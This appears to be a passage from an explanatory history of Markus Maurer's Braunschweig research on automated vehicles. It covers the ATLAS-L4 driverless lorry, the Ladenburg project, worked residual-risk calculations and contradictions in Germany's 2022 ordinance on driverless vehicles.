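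Some hazardous events remain, and they can be dangerous even at low speed. In an example with invented numbers, a faulty command steers the vehicle towards the traffic at an angle of 10° when it is half a metre from the lane, and it crosses the line after about one second. A car approaching at 120 km/h needs about 70 m to stop even if its driver reacts instantly, so any driver closer than that has to swerve. In ISO 26262 terms, the severity is high and controllability is poor, because only the approaching driver can still prevent the crash. Steering therefore needs strong protection against faults even in a slow vehicle. The system must also never switch to driverless operation while a human is driving at motorway speed, and it must not run into the workers it protects.

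The same reason limits what aFAS could show about automated driving in general. Its way of handling failures in a driverless vehicle was good, but it depended on the vehicle driving on the hard shoulder at walking pace.

### A lorry that should know its own limits

A lorry on the open motorway needs a better solution. One approach is for the vehicle to keep track of what it can currently do, which Maurer's group called self-awareness. The idea goes back to the trip to Odense, after which the Munich group wanted its next system to assess its own quality.

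They had tried out parts of it on MOBILE, an electric test vehicle with a separate motor and separate steering for each wheel. In 2011 the group gave MOBILE a central store from which other components could read information on the vehicle's current abilities. Maurer had seen the lack of such a store as a shortcoming of production cars. Because students kept installing new, barely tested programs, the group also developed a method that used probabilities to detect faults in individual control units.

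The group later spent five years building autoELF, a driverless family car, in the research project UNICARagil. The car was meant for passengers who would otherwise need someone to accompany them. Engineers still had to be able to intervene during tests, so the project built a special workplace for a test driver. In April 2023 autoELF drove on a closed test site in Aldenhoven.

The work returned to public roads with ATLAS-L4, a project begun in January 2022 to develop a lorry that drives between logistics centres on the motorway without a driver. "L4" stands for Level 4, at which no human needs to be ready to take over as long as the system stays within the conditions it was designed for. The lorry maker MAN coordinated the project, which had twelve partners and a total budget of 59.1 million euros.

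A German law of 2021, passed after Leonie's first drive, allows "autonomous" driving on defined routes if a technical supervisor oversees the vehicle, so the partners also built a control centre. In April 2024 the Federal Motor Transport Authority granted the project a test permit, the first at this level for a maker of commercial vehicles. The first motorway drive followed, with the transport minister, Volker Wissing, on board.

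At the start of the project, TU Braunschweig (2022) announced that Maurer's institute would mainly work on concepts for the safe operation of such lorries and for their self-awareness. TÜV SÜD was to assess the safety of the vehicles and test whether the simulations matched reality. The joint final report, *Gemeinsamer Schlussbericht* (Anderle, Lippert and colleagues, 2025), treats Braunschweig's work on self-awareness as part of the development of the driving functions. The partners also described the system as a whole using an architecture framework that Maurer had published in 2018 with Gerrit Bagschik, Marcus Nolte and S. Ernst, so his influence extended beyond his institute's share of the project.

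The partners presented their results in May 2025. According to TU Braunschweig's *Driverless trucks on the road are becoming a reality* (2025), they had met all the project's goals, including a redundant braking system, a steering system for Level 4 and a working control centre. The lorry was still a prototype, and the partners had identified details to settle before series production.

The headline overstated what the drives had shown, much as in 2010. A safety driver was on board every time the lorry drove on public roads. The drives could therefore test how well it steered, braked and perceived the traffic, but not how it would manage with only its self-assessment and a supervisor in a distant control centre in place of the driver.

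## Risk, law and society: the Ladenburg project, the edited books and the dispute over what "safe" means

A driverless lorry will eventually cause an accident, however well it monitors its own condition. Whether it may use public roads depends on how much harm people are willing to tolerate, which test drives cannot determine. Maurer had faced the same problem at Audi, where an emergency brake that prevented some injuries could cause others. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer recall in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) that in 2002 the business ethicist Karl Homann called for an open discussion with society about the risks of such brakes before they went on sale. In 2005 Maurer and Christoph Stiller edited a book on driver assistance that included a chapter by Homann on public acceptance.

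Maurer also worked with lawyers. He and fourteen others, including Gasser and Arzt, wrote *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* (Legal Consequences of Increasing Vehicle Automation), a report for the Federal Highway Research Institute.

### The Ladenburg project

The largest of these joint efforts was "Villa Ladenburg", a project on autonomous driving that the Daimler and Benz Foundation ran from 2012 and funded with about 1.5 million euros. It is named after the town near Heidelberg where the foundation is based. Maurer was the spokesman of the core team, which also included mechanical engineer J. Christian Gerdes of Stanford University, transport researcher Barbara Lenz of DLR and Hermann Winner of TU Darmstadt. More than twenty researchers from engineering, law, psychology, ethics and the social sciences took part. They wanted to find out what society would have to settle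 before driverless vehicles joined ordinary traffic.

People from so many fields can easily talk about different vehicles without noticing, so the core team described four that everyone could use as examples: a motorway pilot that lets the driver do something else, a car that parks itself, a car that drives itself almost everywhere but still has a steering wheel, and a vehicle on demand with no place for a driver. Questions about liability have different answers for the motorway pilot, where a person can take over, and the vehicle on demand.

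The project led to the book *Autonomes Fahren* (2015) and its English edition, *Autonomous Driving* (2016). Maurer, Gerdes, Lenz and Winner edited both books, which are free to read. In one chapter, Walther Wachenfeld and Winner predicted that the first accident caused by an automated vehicle would lead people to question its release, and they wanted the basis for that release to be transparent. In another, Armin Grunwald examined how society deals with the risks of autonomous driving.

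The carmaker Daimler-Benz had set up the foundation in 1986. The two are legally separate, and there is no public evidence that the company interfered with the findings. It more likely influenced the choice of subject. A project on the conditions for introducing autonomous cars spends less time on whether a city would do better with fewer cars. The core team's careers suggest a similar leaning, since Maurer came from Audi, Winner from Bosch, and Gerdes had worked in Daimler-Benz research. The book is therefore a good guide to the problems that informed supporters of the technology saw, but a weaker guide to the case against it.

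Maurer's other edited books are mainly for engineers. The first volume of *Automotive Systems Engineering* appeared in 2013, and a second, which he edited with Winner and Günther Prokop, appeared in 2018. He also joined the editors of the standard German handbook on driver assistance for its fourth edition (2024), the first to include "automated driving" in its title. The English version is dated 2026.

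His work with Gerdes went on as well. They had published together on a development tool for vehicle control in 2011, and in a later project Maurer's institute and Gerdes' Stanford group studied how values should enter driving decisions. Such decisions come up on any street with parked cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child could step out 5 m ahead, and that the car reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 6 m/s². It can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

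0.3 · v + v² / 12 ≤ 5 m

This gives about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h. At that speed a 500 m street takes 81 s, compared with 36 s at the usual limit of 50 km/h. Somebody has to decide how much delay to accept for a smaller risk to the child, and a programmer who simply enters a speed is making that decision.

### Why "safe" cannot mean free of risk

Nearly everyone agrees that automated vehicles must be safe, but people mean different things by "safe". Torsten Fleischer, who studies technology and society, calls the word an "open signifier", a term that each listener interprets in their own way. In everyday language, it usually means free from any danger. The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

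Maurer and his co-authors hold that only the second meaning is workable in road traffic. Developers cannot foresee every situation in open traffic, so their requirements will have gaps. Sensors have limits and components fail. A car can make up for some of this by driving more slowly, but then it provides less of the mobility it was built for. In a 2023 talk, Maurer called the remaining risk the "inherent risk" of autonomous road vehicles. Developers can reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it, so they need a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk is tolerable. Graubohm and Maurer ask for early disclosure of residual risk to give the public a basis for debating this limit.

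In 2025 Marcus Nolte, Niklas Braun, Fleischer, V. Kolarova and others presented the idea of inherent risk to a legal audience in a two-part article in the traffic law journal *Neue Zeitschrift für Verkehrsrecht* (NZV).

The argument shows that zero risk cannot be a condition for approval, but not where the limit should lie or that society must admit the vehicles at all. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026), which Maurer co-wrote, counts "Vision Zero", the policy of aiming for no road deaths, among the unrealistic expectations. The argument is a weaker objection to that policy than this suggests, because supporters can accept that some risk will remain next year and still refuse to call any number of deaths acceptable in the long run.

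### A thousand vans at a crosswalk

Salem and colleagues, including Maurer, developed the Risk Management Core to make the comparison between actual and acceptable risk explicit. Engineers look for hazards, estimate their risk and compare it with a risk acceptance criterion. If the risk is too high, they change the system and start again.

In their example, an automated van approaches a crosswalk near a junction in a town. Its rules require it to stop if a pedestrian is near the crosswalk, because that person probably wants to use it. The rules do not cover people who cross the road a little before the crosswalk, so the van drives on at its normal speed. The general hazard is that a vehicle hits someone on foot, and the hazardous event is a collision with a pedestrian in front of a crosswalk. This can happen without any part of the van failing, because the gap is in its rules.

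To estimate the risk, Salem and colleagues imagine 1,000 vans in Berlin, each driving 22 hours a day. They assume that every van has three near misses a year at crosswalks and that one in 3,000 such incidents is fatal. The fleet therefore causes one death a year:

1,000 · 22 h · 365 ≈ 8 · 10⁶ hours per year

1 / (8 · 10⁶) ≈ 1.25 · 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

The criterion is the positive risk balance, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017. Under it, automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving. Berlin's drivers cover 8.623 · 10⁹ km a year at an average of 24 km/h, and from 2006 to 2011 there was one fatal accident involving a pedestrian at a crosswalk:

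8.623 · 10⁹ / 24 ≈ 3.59 · 10⁸ hours per year

(1/6) / (3.59 · 10⁸) ≈ 4.64 · 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour

The vans are about 270 times as dangerous as human drivers in this respect, so they fail. To pass, the whole fleet could cause at most one such death in about 270 years.

The paper gives Berlin's mileage as 10⁶ km, a misprint for 10⁹ km that would reverse this verdict. With the printed figure, human drivers would cause 4.64 · 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the vans would pass easily. That figure is implausible because it would mean that the average Berliner accounts for less than 3 km of driving a year.

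Salem and colleagues assumed the van figures to demonstrate the method, so the result is not evidence about real vans. The human figure comes from real records but rests on a single accident, so the true rate could be more than five times as high, or far lower. The imagined vans would fail either way, but a better fleet could pass or fail depending on the true human rate.

Collecting the missing data on the road would take too long. As with Leonie's demonstration drive, after n hours without a death the true death rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that it is below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 6.5 · 10⁹ hours without a death, which would take some 800 years. Developers therefore have to work from near misses, accident databases and simulations. They then need to know how many near misses end in a death, a number that Salem and colleagues had to assume.

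The remedy in the example is a new rule. The van must work out from the whole traffic situation whether someone intends to cross, and not only from how close they are to the crosswalk. This removes the hazardous event, though only from a list of two scenarios. In the next round, the engineers consider cases in which the van departs from its rules, for instance because it overlooks the pedestrian. The two risks together must stay below the limit:

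r(intended behaviour) + r(deviations) < r(acceptable)

The second term is hard to measure even while the van is driving, because a system that has missed a pedestrian does not detect the miss. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) suggest indirect signs such as the uncertainty of the perception software, the weather and the time of day. Maurer did not co-write the paper, which came from Braunschweig and two other universities.

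### Who decides how much is acceptable

The example applies the positive risk balance to one kind of accident, although the criterion concerns overall harm. Vans that did badly at crosswalks could still meet it if they prevented enough deaths elsewhere. Philip Koopman and William Widen, two American critics of such totals, call this a "risk subsidy". Suppose, with invented numbers, that human driving kills 90 car occupants and 10 pedestrians, and automated driving kills 40 occupants and 20 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, but the risk doubles for pedestrians, who may not benefit from the new cars.

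In *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), Marvin Loba of Maurer's institute and his co-authors therefore ask for criteria both for the whole operation and for particular scenarios. This would catch the case above if the list of scenarios included pedestrians. But it would also require society to agree on many limits rather than one.

Salem and colleagues leave the choice of criterion to negotiations in society and do not describe how these would work. A 2022 EU regulation requires the manufacturer to define the criteria, but classes any risk above that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle as unreasonable. This standard is stricter than one based on the Berlin statistics, which include drunk and tired drivers. It is closer to the attentive driver in Maurer's dissertation, but nobody keeps accident figures for careful drivers alone.

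Braun and colleagues concede that even a vehicle that meets its criterion may not win public acceptance, and add that people often judge a risk differently after an accident than before it. Grunwald's chapter in the Ladenburg book is more encouraging, since he found that people accept risks when they see enough benefit. But they usually do so without being given a number, so it is unclear how they would respond to a manufacturer that announced one expected death a year.

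The case for openness rests partly on the consequences of concealment. In October 2023 California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permit for driverless tests after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. The authority also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. This shows that a company can lose its permit through concealment, but not that an honest figure beforehand would have reassured anyone.

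### A German law that forbids what it permits

Lawmakers also have to choose between the two meanings of "safe". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examined how they did so in rules from the United Nations, the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its co-authors included Maurer and Hans Steege of the University of Stuttgart's Institute of Economics and Law.

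They found the British act of 2024 the most consistent. It requires vehicles to travel to an "acceptably safe standard", although the detailed rules were still missing. The UN and EU rules also allow for residual risk, but do not define risk itself.

An ordinance of 2022, the AFGBV, sets out how driverless vehicles get their permits under Germany's law of 2021. Their operation must not endanger anyone's life or limb, and the authority must revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Nobody can rule them out for a moving vehicle, so these rules, taken literally, forbid the vehicles that the ordinance is meant to permit. If a vehicle has stopped in what the ordinance calls a risk-minimal state and is a hazard there, the operator must remove it immediately, although a state of minimal risk still has some risk by definition.

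Other passages of the same ordinance are more lenient. One requires that the vehicle not endanger people significantly beyond the usual risk of local traffic, and another requires test cases to show that it is safer than human drivers. A developer therefore has to meet three standards: no hazard, about the same risk as today, and less risk than today.

The literal reading fits the ordinance's wording, but a court would probably not adopt it. In 1978, in a case about the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court held that lawmakers cannot demand absolute certainty from a technology and that citizens must bear the remote risks that remain. The authorities do not seem to read the ordinance literally either, since they granted the ATLAS-L4 lorry its test permit in 2024. The wording is therefore more likely to cause legal uncertainty than an actual ban. Nolte and colleagues themselves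 expect that companies may have to go to court to find out what the rules require.

They also found a technical error in the ordinance. At junctions, a car must stay at least three seconds from a possible collision, about 42 m at 50 km/h, or its maker must justify the exception with a safety evaluation. The ordinance refers the maker to ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronics. But a car can pull out too early even when it is working as designed, a problem covered by a different standard, ISO 21448.

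Nolte and colleagues recommend that lawmakers remove the contradictions, consider harm other than injury, such as inconvenience to the public, and encourage developers to record how they weighed conflicting interests. The contradictions are real, though the review was written as part of ATLAS-L4, whose coordinator, MAN, would benefit from clearer and more lenient rules. In 2022, Udo Steininger of the inspection company TÜV SÜD had already criticised the demand for absolute safety. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, has since complained about the removal clause, and in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) it asks for a workable interpretation in line with the rules for ordinary vehicles.

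### Putting the residual risk on paper

Maurer's group tried out its own advice on autoELF and the three other prototypes of UNICARagil. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer divided the path to the public demonstration in May 2023 into five stages, from manual driving at about 5 km/h to automated driving in front of visitors. Before each stage, the developers had to write down the limits of their components and what could go wrong. Safety engineers compared this with the safety requirements and sent deficient work back. An outside certification agency made a recommendation, and a committee then decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

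Loba and colleagues report that people in the project communicated better about risk and that conflicts between design aims became explicit. This is the team's assessment of its own process, in a project on a closed track. The documents were also written for a committee that knew the project, an easier audience than the public.

For vehicles on the market, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025), which Maurer again co-authored, proposes a written argument that is developed along with the vehicle. The argument starts with a claim, for example that a lorry causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. Narrower claims support it, such as that the lorry recognises heavy snowfall, and evidence supports those. Once the lorry is in service, the company counts how often it fails to recognise snow. If this happens too often,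 the engineers must check their assumptions and may have to change the sensors or restrict where the lorry drives, and they must then revise the argument.

Companies often write such arguments at the end, from whatever evidence they already have. Starting early should make it harder to leave out awkward questions. But Loba, Graubohm and colleagues also want the document to protect the company and its managers from liability after an accident, which may make it less candid than one written only to inform.

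In 2026 Braun and colleagues applied the same thinking to weapons, using air defence as their example. A missile that destroys an attacking aircraft over a city also drops debris on the city. They distinguish the unintended harm the system causes from the intended harm to the attacker and from the harm the attacker would do if nobody stopped it. Reducing the intended harm would make the weapon useless, so they leave it to military decisions and the law of war. The unintended harm has to be weighed against the harm an attack would do, which is extremely hard to estimate because it depends on what an enemy will do.

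They do not regard this as a risk subsidy, because the benefit and the damage belong to the same scenario. Yet the debris may fall on people the missile did not protect. Openness is also harder here than on the road. Braun and colleagues want the public to know about the balance of risks but advise against full transparency, since the details could help an attacker. They leave open how much people living near a launcher should be told.
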